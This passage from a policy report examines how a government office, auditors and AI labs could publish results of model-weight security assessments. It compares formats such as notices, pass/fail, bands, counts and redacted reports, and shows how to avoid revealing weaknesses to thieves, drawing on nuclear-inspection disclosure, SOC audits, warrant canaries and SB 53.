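The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to any person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. The office therefore may not classify D's result to protect D's reputation or to protect D from rivals that want to advertise better results.

The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose. Suppose D is still below SL3 partly because the office took five months to pass on a warning. The joined file would then help a thief and embarrass the office. An official may classify it because it would help a thief, even though this also hides the delay. The honest solution is to classify the link between D and its gap, and publish an admission that the office was slow to warn a lab.

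One way to check the motive is to ask whether the office would classify the same kind of file if every lab had passed. The Air Force could say yes, since it hid both passing and failing grades in nuclear inspections, but Hans Kristensen still suspected that it wanted to avoid embarrassment. Such suspicions are hard to settle because the phrase "damage to the national security" is vague. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to set up a task force to define it strictly.

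### What the government cannot classify

Because the government must own, produce, commission or control whatever it classifies, who produced a document can matter more than what is in it.

| Document about Larkfield | Could an official classify it? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's own safety report | No, unless Larkfield wrote it for the government |
| An attestation by an auditor that Larkfield hired | No, for the same reason |
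| An assessment that a contractor wrote for the office | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| The office's own report | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| The office's copy of an internal Larkfield document | Uncertain, and it would not give the government control of the original |

The sentence "Larkfield's second site does not meet SL3" could therefore be classified in the office's report and unclassified in Larkfield's. Classifying the office's report would not stop Larkfield from publishing the sentence, provided that Larkfield relied on its own knowledge and not on that report. The government already plans classified assessments of private companies' products. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models.

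Quist drew a stricter conclusion from the same condition, arguing that if the government leaves the individual items unguarded, it doesn't control them and cannot classify the collection. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the present order, which expressly allows officials to classify compilations of unclassified items. The office can restrict access to a memo it wrote even if it has no control over the newspaper articles quoted in it. But Quist was right that this restriction does not stop outsiders from collecting the same articles.

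The order of publication can therefore determine whether classification would help. The government published the September report on Larkfield last, so the office could have classified the revealing part. If Larkfield's report had come last, the office could only have asked Larkfield to withhold information. Likewise, the office cannot classify the announcements by A, B and C, so it can protect D and E only before it publishes the total.

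### A weaker alternative

An office that cannot justify classifying a document may still be able to treat it as controlled unclassified information, a category under Executive Order 13556 for information that needs careful handling. This category might suit the list that matches code numbers to labs, if the office decides that the list doesn't meet the standard for classification. It is also more practical than classification when the office needs to discuss a problem with a lab's engineers, who may not have security clearances.

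The label mainly governs how people store and share a document. It does not by itself justify refusing a FOIA request, so the office would still need one of the Act's exemptions. A Pentagon proposal would change this for defense records by letting the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information despite public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The proposal probably would not help a civilian office that assesses AI labs.

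## Choosing the format of a public statement

An assessor who cannot publish a full report can still publish a one-line notice, a signed statement that the lab passed, a combined result for several labs, or a report with some passages blacked out. More detail usually helps both the public and a thief, so the aim is to find a format that informs the public much better while giving a thief only a little more help.

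Suppose the government office has just assessed labs A to E against SL3. A, B and C met it. D fell short because its checks on suppliers are inadequate, and it can't fix them before March. E fell short because too many employees can reach its weights. So far, only the office and the labs know any of this.

### A notice that an assessment took place

The least revealing statement is that the office assessed all five labs between July and September. It shows the public that an independent assessor has been inside the labs while giving a thief almost no information.

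Readers may mistake the notice for approval. Lab D could truthfully advertise itself as "independently assessed", so the notice should explain that it doesn't report a result. The office also has to use the same format for all five labs. If A, B and C receive passes while D and E receive only notices, readers will infer that D and E failed.

A missing notice needs an explanation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects security at nuclear power plants and tests each plant with mock attacks every three years. In its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025, the NRC explained that a lapse in government funding and an unplanned outage had kept it from finishing one inspection, at the River Bend plant. It completed the work early in 2026. An innocent explanation like this does little harm to security and keeps readers from imagining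 a worse one. But if a publisher explains every innocent gap, the unexplained ones start to look suspicious.

A bare notice is suitable for a first round of assessments, when the standard is still unsettled, and for periods when several labs have serious faults they can't yet fix.

### Met or not met

Accountants already produce restricted and public versions of the same kind of security assessment. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine a company's controls over security and sometimes over related matters such as confidentiality. In a type 2 examination, the more thorough kind, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The report describes the system, the tests and the results, so the company shares it only with readers who know enough to use it, typically customers who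 have signed a confidentiality agreement.

A SOC 3 report is based on the same criteria and the same kind of work as a SOC 2 report, but anyone may read it. It contains the auditor's opinion, the company's assertion that its controls were effective, and a short description of the system's boundaries and the company's main commitments to customers. It leaves out the individual tests and their results.

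A SOC 3 report can hide control failures. An auditor may find that a control failed in a few of the sampled cases and still conclude that the controls as a whole met the criteria. The SOC 3 report gives only that favourable conclusion, without the failed cases listed in the SOC 2 report. This is a reasonable trade-off for weight security, because a thief would value the list of failed cases more than almost anything else in the SOC 2 report.

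The office could publish statements like this about A, B and C without much risk to them, but statements about D and E are harder to write safely. If the office publishes only passes, readers will work out who failed, just as they could from a total and three announcements. If it adds that D did not meet SL3, it identifies D as a target for thieves. No wording avoids both problems, but the office could withhold all five results until D and E have temporary protections.

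A missing pass is weaker evidence of failure when labs hire their own auditors at irregular times, because it has many innocent explanations. A yes-or-no result works best then, or when every lab in the group has passed.

### What a pass needs to include

The main objection to a bare pass is that it tells people nothing, or makes them feel safer than they should. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized the NRC's public letters and annual reports on these grounds, calling them "meaningless to the public" (POGO, 2008). The annual report did not name the plants, so people living near Indian Point could learn nothing from it about that plant. The letters did not adequately explain the criteria or how inspectors worked.

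POGO also gave reasons to distrust good results. According to the group, plants learned of a mock attack six to eight months ahead, chose which guards would take part, and knew the start time to within two or three hours. POGO considered the mock attackers too few and too lightly armed. One of its staff had attended more than 50 such tests at nuclear weapons sites and seen failures at most of them, so the group found it hard to believe that a year of NRC inspections had produced only five findings.

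These criticisms are mostly about the tests, which the public could have known about without learning anything useful to an attacker about a particular plant. A resident who knew that the guards had months of warning could have discounted a good result without knowing about the plant's fences or cameras. In the same consultation, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) argued that the public could make informed judgements about plant security without information that would help terrorists attack.

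The reply to the objection is therefore to publish the criteria, the scope, the date and the assessor's access along with the pass. Instead of "Lab A met SL3", the office could write:

> From July 1 to September 30, Lab A met SL3, as RAND defined it in 2024, everywhere it stored or ran its most capable models. Assessors spent ten weeks at the lab, chose their own samples and tested the controls themselves.

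Outsiders can now argue about whether SL3 is enough, whether a ten-week visit was long enough, and whether the result is too old. The extra detail is of little use to a thief, because RAND's definitions are already public, the dates mostly show how old the result is, and the length of the visit reveals nothing about the defences.

Two of the four details, the criteria and the scope, still need care. If the criteria consist of 200 specific controls, a thief can infer from a pass that A probably has all 200. Criteria that describe the attacker a lab should stop, as RAND's levels do, reveal much less. The scope can also reveal a gap, because a thief who reads "everywhere except the second site" learns which site nobody checked. The assessor should widen the assessment to include that site or, if that is impossible, avoid issuing a pass that readers would take to cover the whole lab.

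The assessor's access should be rated on a separate scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Work behind the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months, with limited internal information and heavy reliance on what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
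| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and direct evidence | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion |

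Assurance levels (AALs) are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels (SLs). An SL describes the kind of thief a lab should be able to stop, and an AAL describes how thoroughly someone checked that it can. "SL4 at AAL-1" is an ambitious claim with little evidence, and a cautious insurer might prefer "SL3 at AAL-2", a more modest claim that was checked more thoroughly.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

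Under one proposal, auditors would prepare three versions of their findings. The full report would give the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and would go to the company's board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor could attest that the company's published summary is fair.

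This is close to the fuller statement about A, and it seems a sound default when the results are good. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to be downgraded automatically when something important changes, and they imagine a public tracker with up-to-date conclusions. These updates would help customers, but they suit weight security less well because a thief could learn almost to the day when a lab's protection had weakened. For findings about weights, the assessor could send notice of a downgrade privately and give the public certificate a fixed expiry date.

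### A level or a band

The office could publish the level each lab reached instead of a yes or no. If it reported that lab D was at SL2, the public would learn how far D has to go, but a thief would also learn how large an operation the theft would take. A criminal gang would know that it had a fair chance. One of five levels can convey up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes or no, and much of the extra information would help someone planning an attack on D.

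Broad bands reduce this problem, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them for two decades. Before September 11, 2001, it published almost everything about its security inspections, according to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008). After the attacks, it first withheld information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit. The commissioners then widened the rule to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful", which covers nearly any fact about a plant's security. In August 2004, the agency withdrew all its security inspection results. The commissioners partly reversed this in April 2006, when they agreed to release the cover letters of inspection reports without details of any finding.

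The letters are carefully worded to limit what they reveal. The NRC rates findings as Green (very low significance), White, Yellow or Red. In a template from the NRC's *Sample Cover Letters* (2009), a security letter gives the number of Green findings but reports anything worse only as "greater than Green", without the colour. It also states that the plant "promptly corrected or compensated for" the deficiencies before the inspectors left. Readers can tell from this that the plant has dealt with the danger, but not whether it has fixed the weakness permanently or only compensated for it, for example by posting extra guards.

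Under an inspection manual chapter that the NRC (2026) reissued in May, the agency withholds reports that contain sensitive security information but releases their cover letters once staff have removed any sensitive attachment. In July, it released an entry for a security inspection, *R.E. Ginna Nuclear Power Plant* (NRC, 2026), which names the plant.

However, a band can hide too much. According to the NRC's report for 2025, eight mock-attack exercises since 2018 were "ineffective", meaning the plant did not show that it could carry out its defence plan effectively. All eight led to Green findings, the rating for "very low security significance". A resident who read that phrase in a letter would probably not guess that the plant's defence had failed a mock attack. The NRC may have had good reasons for each rating, but the public cannot see them.

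Bands can also be so broad that nearly everyone falls into the same one. In March, the NRC (2026) reported that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in its highest performance category for safety and security. Readers learn little about any one of those 90 reactors but more about the other five.

For the five labs, the office could use two bands, "no serious shortfall" and "a serious shortfall, now corrected or compensated for". D and E would go in the second band only after putting temporary protections in place. A nuclear plant can post more guards within hours, but D might have to stop using some equipment and E might have to cut off many employees' access, which would slow their work. If a lab cannot or will not take such steps, the band would be false, and the office should go back to a notice for all five.

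### A count across labs

A count seems safer because it doesn't identify anyone. The NRC publishes one every year for its mock attacks. In 2025, it carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections and cancelled three more.

| Outcome of the exercise | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |

The public learns that most defences worked and some did not. POGO complained in 2008 that the NRC did not disclose how many exercises it ran, so the current report addresses at least that complaint.

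Counts are easy to misread when the assessor's effort changes. The NRC made 168 findings in 184 security inspections in 2023 and 64 in 162 in 2025, so findings per inspection fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. Plants may have improved, but the agency attributes part of the fall since 2024 to a change in its inspections, and from June 2025 its inspectors generally examined only the minimum number of samples. Future totals will be even harder to compare. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes new inspections that need about half the resources, and after 2028 the agency plans to watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. An assessor who publishes a count should also publish how much testing produced it.

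Counting the labs that met SL3 also lets readers identify those that didn't by subtraction. If the office reports that "three of five met SL3" and A, B and C announce that they did, readers know that D and E did not. The office can reduce this exposure by counting tests instead of labs, as the NRC does with exercises. Suppose it ran eight tests at each lab and reports that 36 of the 40 were passed. If A, B and C announce that they passed all of theirs, readers know that the four failures occurred at D, E or both, but not which, or whether either lab missed SL3.

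From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of critical safety incidents, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few large developers, even a total of one could let readers guess which developer was involved. A total of zero would not rule out stolen weights, because the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or leads to harm from a catastrophic risk.

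A count makes sense when the group is large, or when the public needs to know about the industry rather than a particular lab.

### A summary by control area

A regulator can show the public where the industry is weak by dividing its findings by subject. Of the NRC's 61 findings at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity, six concerned the plants' defence strategies and their own testing programs, and five came from the mock-attack inspections. Inspectors checked security training 27 times and made no findings. Lawmakers and plant managers can see where attention should go, while an attacker learns that cybersecurity is a common weakness but not which plants are affected or what the flaws are.

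The same table would be riskier if it covered five labs. Suppose the office reports nine faults, with six in access to the weights, two in supplier checks and one in building security. A thief could infer from the six access faults that most of the labs probably have the problem, and would then know where to start at any of them. Only one lab has the building fault, and a local news story about unfinished construction might reveal which one.

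The office can merge small categories and wait until the labs have repaired most of the faults. It should not publish the same breakdown for each lab, because that would show how each one performed. A summary by area is most useful when several labs have already dealt with the same problem and other companies or standards writers can learn from it.

### A redacted report

A redacted report contains much more than the formats discussed so far, but readers can't judge what is missing. Two existing rules deal with this problem differently.

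The first comes from the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for products such as the chips in passports and bank cards. An independent laboratory evaluates each product against a document called a security target, which describes what the product should protect, from which threats and by what means. The full document may contain design secrets, so the manufacturer can publish a sanitised version that removes or paraphrases proprietary technical details. This version must still be a real representation of the full one, so it cannot omit anything a reader needs to understand the product's security properties or the scope of the evaluation.

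The EU's version of the scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is more specific. The manufacturer may shorten the description of the product and of how its security functions work, but must keep the security objectives and requirements, and whatever readers need to know about the threats. The certification body must ensure that the shortened version agrees with the full one.

By this standard, a redacted report on A could leave out how the lab arranges its controls. A redacted report on D could not leave out the supplier checks without saying so, because readers would conclude that D met SL3. Manufacturers have an easier task because they usually publish after a product has passed, so they are hiding designs rather than failures. If the truth about D is too dangerous to publish, the office should choose a shorter format, because a notice that leaves out nearly everything misleads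 people less than a long report that leaves out only the bad news.

The second rule, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lets a developer redact the documents that the law requires it to publish, such as its safety framework, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

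Larkfield should therefore explain its redactions rather than just black out the text. It might write, "We have removed details of how we monitor access to the weights, because they would help an intruder." The explanation need only be as specific as the reasons for the redaction allow, so Larkfield can be vaguer if even a description would reveal the secret. This exception is sensible, because a precise label on every gap would show a thief where to look, but it also gives an excuse to a lab that simply prefers to say less.

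The same law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A redaction that reversed the meaning of a passage could probably break this rule, and the five-year requirement would preserve the evidence. The redaction rule and the ban don't apply to independent auditors or government offices, which could still follow both with little effort. An assessor would do best to combine the Common Criteria rule with California's, so that the public version reaches the same overall conclusion as the full one and readers know what kind of material is missing and why.

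Redaction can also reduce secrecy when an agency has withheld too much. In 2004, the NRC began to withhold all inspection information about some nuclear fuel facilities, including ordinary safety information. Three years later, the commissioners told staff to redact and release many of the safety documents. After discussions with the National Academy of Sciences about publishing a study of spent nuclear fuel, they had also asked a task force how far the agency could withhold information under what the NRC called a "compilation or mosaic approach". A mosaic argument can justify almost any redaction, so an assessor should be able to name the inference that each one prevents.

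### A full report after repair

POGO wanted the NRC to publish far more after a plant's defence failed in a mock attack, though without revealing current vulnerabilities. Its list included the result, when and why the defence failed, whether the attackers reached their targets, what damage they could have done, whether other plants might have the same problem, and how the tested plant fixed it.

POGO's best evidence was a failed test at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where mock attackers overwhelmed the guards and reached nuclear material. The laboratory took temporary measures, and after a major news magazine reported the story, the government ordered improvements in training and weapons testing at its other nuclear sites. POGO also said that film of guards sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant made operators of other plants more vigilant, because they wanted to avoid similar publicity.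 These are anecdotes from a group that campaigns for openness, but they fit Swire's point that disclosure can improve security by holding managers accountable.

The office could publish a full account of D's supplier problem once the repair has passed a retest. The public would learn what went wrong, how long it lasted and whether the office did its job well. A thief would learn about a weakness that no longer exists at D, but might also learn about habits that D still has.

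The larger danger is to the other labs. If C buys from the same supplier and has the same fault, D's report reveals a weakness that C hasn't fixed. "After repair" therefore has to mean after every affected lab has fixed the fault, and the office may have to warn some labs it doesn't assess. The report should also explain the failure without detailing the defences around it, since most of those will still be in use.

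If D takes three years to fix its supplier checks, a full report published after the fix may come too late for customers who relied on D in those years without knowing about the fault. The office should therefore publish a less detailed statement in the meantime and save the full report for faults whose lessons justify the wait.

### Choosing between the formats

The public version doesn't have to satisfy everyone, because some readers can receive a fuller one. Officials in the affected states can receive the NRC's sensitive security reports if they can protect them. In June the NRC (2026) sent Congress its 2025 results in two parts, one public and one restricted, and noted that none of it was classified. An office that assesses AI labs could likewise give the details to a few people who can act on them. A short public statement is easier to trust when readers know that someone outside both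 the lab and the office has seen the rest.

Publishing the same results in two formats can create a mosaic. For example, the office might name D as the only lab with a serious shortfall, and also publish a summary by area that lists one serious shortfall, in supplier checks. Each statement might be acceptable separately, but together they reveal that D's shortfall is in supplier checks, which gives an attacker a target and a method. The office should therefore choose all its formats before publishing any results.

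A reasonable plan for the five labs would start with the same notice for everyone. Named results could follow once D and E have temporary protections, along with the criteria, scope, date and access. A full account of D's supplier problem could come after March, if the repair passes its retest and no other lab has the same fault.

| Format | What the public learns | What an attacker learns | How it fails | When to choose it |
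|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an assessment | Somebody independent has looked | Almost nothing | Readers take it for approval, or only the weak labs get one | Several serious faults are open, or the standard is new |
| Met or not met | Whether a named lab reached the standard | Which labs are weaker | It means little without criteria, scope, date and access; missing passes expose failures | Every lab passes, or labs hire auditors at irregular times |
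| Level or band | Roughly how good a named lab is | How large an attack might need to be | Exact levels help planning; broad bands hide serious failures | Labs have corrected or compensated for their shortfalls |
| Count across labs | How the industry is doing | The odds that a given lab is weak | Subtraction in small groups; changes in how much the assessor tests | The group is large, or the count covers many tests |
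| Summary by control area | Where the industry is weak | Which methods look promising | A rare fault points to one lab, a common one to nearly all | Several labs have dealt with a shared problem |
| Redacted report | Much of the evidence and reasoning | Context, and sometimes the position of a gap | The cuts change the conclusion, or nobody explains them | The public version can reach the same conclusion as the full one |
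| Full report after repair | What failed, why, and who was responsible | Past weaknesses and lasting habits | Other labs still have the fault, or the report comes too late | Every affected lab has passed a retest |

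## Repeating the statement without adding to the leak

A format that is safe to publish once may reveal sensitive information over twelve issues, because readers compare each issue with the last. If the office that assesses labs A to E changes the date, the wording or the list of labs, readers will look for a reason and sometimes guess it correctly.

Technology companies have already tried this with warrant canaries, which are regular notices that a company has received no secret government demands for its users' data. A company that receives such a demand usually can't disclose it, but it can stop publishing the notice and let readers draw the conclusion. From July 2013, Pinterest's quarterly report contained the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 the figure changed to 0–249 and the reporting period to six months. The digital rights group EFF, which helped run a project tracking canaries,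 saw this as a strong hint that Pinterest had received a demand, because US law offers those bands to companies that have. The band includes zero so that readers can't tell whether a company has received any demands, but this doesn't work if the company has already published exact zeros for two years. If Pinterest had used 0–249 from the start, the 2015 report would not have given this hint.

Most of the changes were harder to interpret. The project ended up with almost seventy canaries, and their owners updated them weeks late, altered the grammar, or removed them and later restored them unchanged. This caused many false alarms. When the data storage company SpiderOak dropped its canary in 2018, it said the canary had only changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that a change is equivalent to a disappearance, and that nobody could know whether SpiderOak had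 received a demand or misunderstood how canaries work. An assessor doesn't want to raise alarms, and a false alarm about a lab could attract the same thieves as a true one.

### Rules for a series

The office should fix its publication dates years ahead. If it publishes whenever a report is ready, a delay suggests an argument over the findings. But a fixed schedule alone makes the problem worse, because a missing report reveals more when the publisher is normally reliable. The office therefore also needs a text it can truthfully publish every quarter, whatever its assessors have found.

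The wording should stay the same apart from the quarter and the results. The NRC's template for public cover letters named the type of any follow-up inspection until October 2011. The NRC then removed it, presumably because the type hinted at how serious the original problem was.

The set of labs should stay the same too, and a new lab should wait before joining. *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019), a section of the US Code, generally lets companies that use its more detailed formats report secret surveillance orders after 180 days, but requires them to leave out the first order for a new product for 540 days. The office could likewise assess lab F for six quarters before including it in the totals. Readers could still compare the totals before and after F joined, but F would have had a year and a half to fix whatever the first assessment found.

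Refusals need as much care as statements. Vitaly Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example. A database holds three secret numbers, and a program refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. The largest number would reveal a secret only if it were 5, because then all three must be 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers. The program can prevent this by deciding from the questions asked and the answers already given, without looking at the secret numbers. It would then refuse the second question even if the largest number were 7 and the answer would have revealed none of the secrets.

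An official who refuses to comment only when the news is bad makes the same mistake. The office should give reporters the same reply about every lab, such as "We publish on fixed dates and do not comment in between." It shouldn't offer good news between issues either. Once an official has told a reporter that C is fine, "no comment" about D sounds as if D failed. The NRC does this on its website, where it replaces security findings with a fixed paragraph about its 2004 decision to withhold details.

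The remaining rule is to keep a release log of every statement made about the labs' security and to check it before each issue. The log should include refusals and answers to reporters, because readers will compare those too.

### How long to wait

Delay is the rule that protects an open weakness most directly. Suppose lab D falls below SL3 in quarter 5 and the office finds the fault at the end of that quarter. D repairs it by the end of quarter 6. If the office publishes at once, the statement exposes an open weakness for one quarter. If it publishes two quarters later, at the end of quarter 7, it exposes none. But if the repair lasts until the end of quarter 9, the same delay leaves the weakness exposed for two quarters. Counting in quarters from the assessment,

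exposure = repair time − delay, or zero if the delay is longer.

| Delay | Date of publication | Exposure if D repairs the fault by the end of quarter 6 | Exposure if D repairs it by the end of quarter 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of quarter 5 | 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
| 2 quarters | End of quarter 7 | None | 2 quarters |
| 4 quarters | End of quarter 9 | None | None |

The office can't know how long a repair will take, but it can plan with a rough distribution. Suppose half of all faults take one quarter to repair, 30% take two, 15% take four and 5% take eight. Immediate publication would then leave the average fault exposed for 2.1 quarters. A two-quarter delay would cut this to 0.6, and a four-quarter delay to 0.2. The first two quarters of delay therefore reduce average exposure by 1.5 quarters, while the next two reduce it by only 0.4.

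Publishing a series undoes some of this protection. With a two-quarter delay, readers learn at the end of quarter 7 that D was below SL3 two quarters earlier, and can estimate a 20% chance that the fault is still open. If the next issue shows D below SL3 again, the chance rises to 40%, because the second result rules out the quickest repairs.

The office could instead hold back D's result until D has finished the repair. The statement would then never overlap with the fault, but publishing the other four results without D's would identify D. Holding back all five results until D is ready would hide which lab has the problem, but would still reveal that one of them does.

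The office can fix this by giving the same reply in good and bad quarters. Each quarter, it publishes an identical notice that it assessed all five labs, and it releases no results until a date that doesn't depend on repairs. This makes the office considerably less candid. If the date is four quarters after the assessment, and D's repairs take until the end of quarter 9, the office withholds sixteen results about the other labs to hide four about D. A can't point to recent official confirmation of its good work, and customers can't tell from the notice whether the year was good or bad.

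### Exact figures or broad bands

An office can also publish sooner if it gives less detail, a trade that the law on secret demands explicitly allows. A company may report its total in bands of 250 for the previous 180 days, or in bands of 100 for a full year that ended at least a year ago. The lowest band starts at zero in both cases. Twitter's *Application for Extension of Time to File Cert Petition* (2023) gives the example of a company that received five demands in a year and can report only that it received between zero and 99.

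Twitter wanted to publish more, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft about the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers, including any zeros, and narrower ranges that started at one, such as 1–24 for all demands combined. It also compared Twitter with Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo, and said Twitter planned to publish such reports regularly. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, but that Twitter could tell users the government's requests affected only a tiny percentage of them. Twitter sued in October 2014, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023).

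The government's argument was about aggregation. Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, told the court that exact figures would show increases and decreases over time, the types of information the government collected, and when a company first received each type of demand. Terrorists and foreign spies could then work out which services were safe for them. The government also argued that if Twitter published its figures, other companies would almost certainly publish theirs, and adversaries could combine them into a comprehensive picture. Twitter objected that the FBI should have judged its report individually. The judges answered that an individual assessment can include the harm an adversary could do by reading the report alongside similar ones from other companies, which is very close to the idea of aggregation risk.

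In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the toughest ordinary test for limits on speech. It held that the government's redactions did not violate the First Amendment because they were narrowly tailored to protect national security. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Judge VanDyke, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, explained that the width of the permitted bands hides trends. Starting the bands at zero hides whether the government has begun to watch a platform, and reporting a band for every type of demand hides which types it uses there.

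The ruling supports secrecy less strongly than it may seem to. The judges relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, so outsiders can't tell how strong it was. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the decision a new low in judicial deference. VanDyke thought the unclassified evidence was enough, but he also gave great weight to the government's factual judgements. The case also concerned information that Twitter had only because the government had sent it demands, so the ruling doesn't give officials a general power to stop Larkfield from describing its own defences.

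The trial judge had also accepted that aggregate numbers could still cause grave harm years later. By the time of the appeal ruling, the figures were more than nine years old. Delaying publication by a few quarters offers protection when a finding concerns a fault that the lab will repair, but much less when it concerns a lasting habit or capability.

Bands of 100 are too wide for five labs, but a band that starts at zero still helps. An exact count exposes D and E as soon as A, B and C announce that they passed. If the office instead reports that "between zero and two" labs missed SL3, the same three announcements leave all four combinations of results for D and E possible. The office would have to use that band even when every lab passed, so the public couldn't tell that quarter from one with two failures. D and E would also look suspicious if they stayed silent while the others announced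 that they passed. Changing the band can't solve that, because the labs control their own announcements.

### When lab, auditor and government all publish

When several organisations publish about the same lab, a finding stays private only as long as the shortest of their delays. The office may wait until the end of quarter 7 to publish D's result for quarter 5. But if D's auditor normally issues a certificate every quarter and skips quarter 5, readers can infer the result without waiting for the office. If D then publishes a plan to finish its supplier checks by the end of quarter 9, readers also learn when D expects to fix the problem.

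This problem could soon become common. The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 also promised to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by then, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the controls include weight security, a lab might publish the date of a planned improvement before its auditor has decided how to describe the gap.

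Anthropic's policy requires that at least one outside reviewer receive a nearly complete version of a Risk Report when the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether any redaction is material to a disagreement with the report. These comments are a valuable check on excessive secrecy, but a reviewer who disputed the security conclusions because of one particular redaction would show a thief which redacted passage matters. The policy forbids reviewers to disclose the redacted content itself. On weight security, they would also do better to comment on a whole chapter than on a single redaction.

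Two accurate versions of the same results can reveal a third figure. The NRC published its 2025 security findings as a total for all sites and, in a longer report to Congress, as a total for power plants alone. Subtracting one from the other gives three findings from six inspections at the nuclear fuel facilities. This does no damage, because the longer report covers those facilities anyway, but two organisations publishing without coordinating could have exposed the same figure without noticing. The NRC's arrangement for its mock attacks is safer in this respect. In 2004, the commissioners told staff to write a classified report to Congress and publish an unclassified version without details of any site, according to an NRC history, so the same people controlled both texts.

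A lab, its auditor and the office could similarly publish one agreed text. They would decide the date, scope and level of detail together, but the auditor alone would control the conclusion so that the lab couldn't use security concerns to bargain for a more favorable one.

A shared release log is less restrictive. Each organisation still publishes its own statements but enters each one in the log beforehand, and someone compares it with the other entries. In this example, the office publishes after a two-quarter delay and D has repaired its fault by the end of quarter 6.

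| Date | Proposed statement | What the log shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of quarter 6 | The office tells a reporter that C has no problems | The office gave the standing reply when asked about D | Give the standing reply |
| Start of quarter 7 | D's auditor writes that D "now" meets SL3 | Nobody has yet published that D was below it | Wait for the office's issue on quarter 6, and drop "now" |
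| End of quarter 7 | The office publishes the results for quarter 5 | The wording and the set of labs match the last issue | Publish |
| Middle of quarter 8 | E announces that "all three sites" meet SL3 | Earlier statements mention two sites | Remove the number |

The log should contain only the statements, not the findings behind them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, usually refuses to share its reports of unrepaired flaws with third parties. The team explains in its disclosure FAQ that such sharing had increased the risk of leaks and slowed repairs (Google Project Zero, 2019).

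### When the pattern has to break

Some events can't wait for the next issue, so the office should publish its rules for exceptions before it needs them. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already using it. It has extended the deadline in ten of 2,103 cases and lists every one, so readers can see that extensions are rare and why each was granted.

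A breach is the clearest reason to speak early. If someone steals B's weights, delay no longer protects B from that thief, and people whom the theft could harm need to know. The office should report on B alone. When reporters ask about the other labs, the office should give its standing reply, because "A, C and E are unaffected" would expose D by leaving it out.

A law may also require B to report an incident by a date that doesn't fit the schedule. B should find out whether the report will become public, include only what the law requires, and enter the text in the shared log. The office should keep to its own date, because a second account in the same week would help readers fill the gaps in the first.

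A change of auditor attracts less attention if every contract has a fixed term. When a lab replaces an auditor unexpectedly after a bad result, it looks like a dismissal, and it may be one. The new auditor should also privately repeat some of the old one's tests before publishing anything, because a stricter auditor could otherwise make the lab seem to have got worse.

When the standard changes, all five labs should switch on the same day, and the office should explain how the change affects the results. The NRC attributed part of its high number of findings in 2023 to cybersecurity inspections that had become part of its regular program the year before. Without that explanation, readers might have blamed the plants alone.

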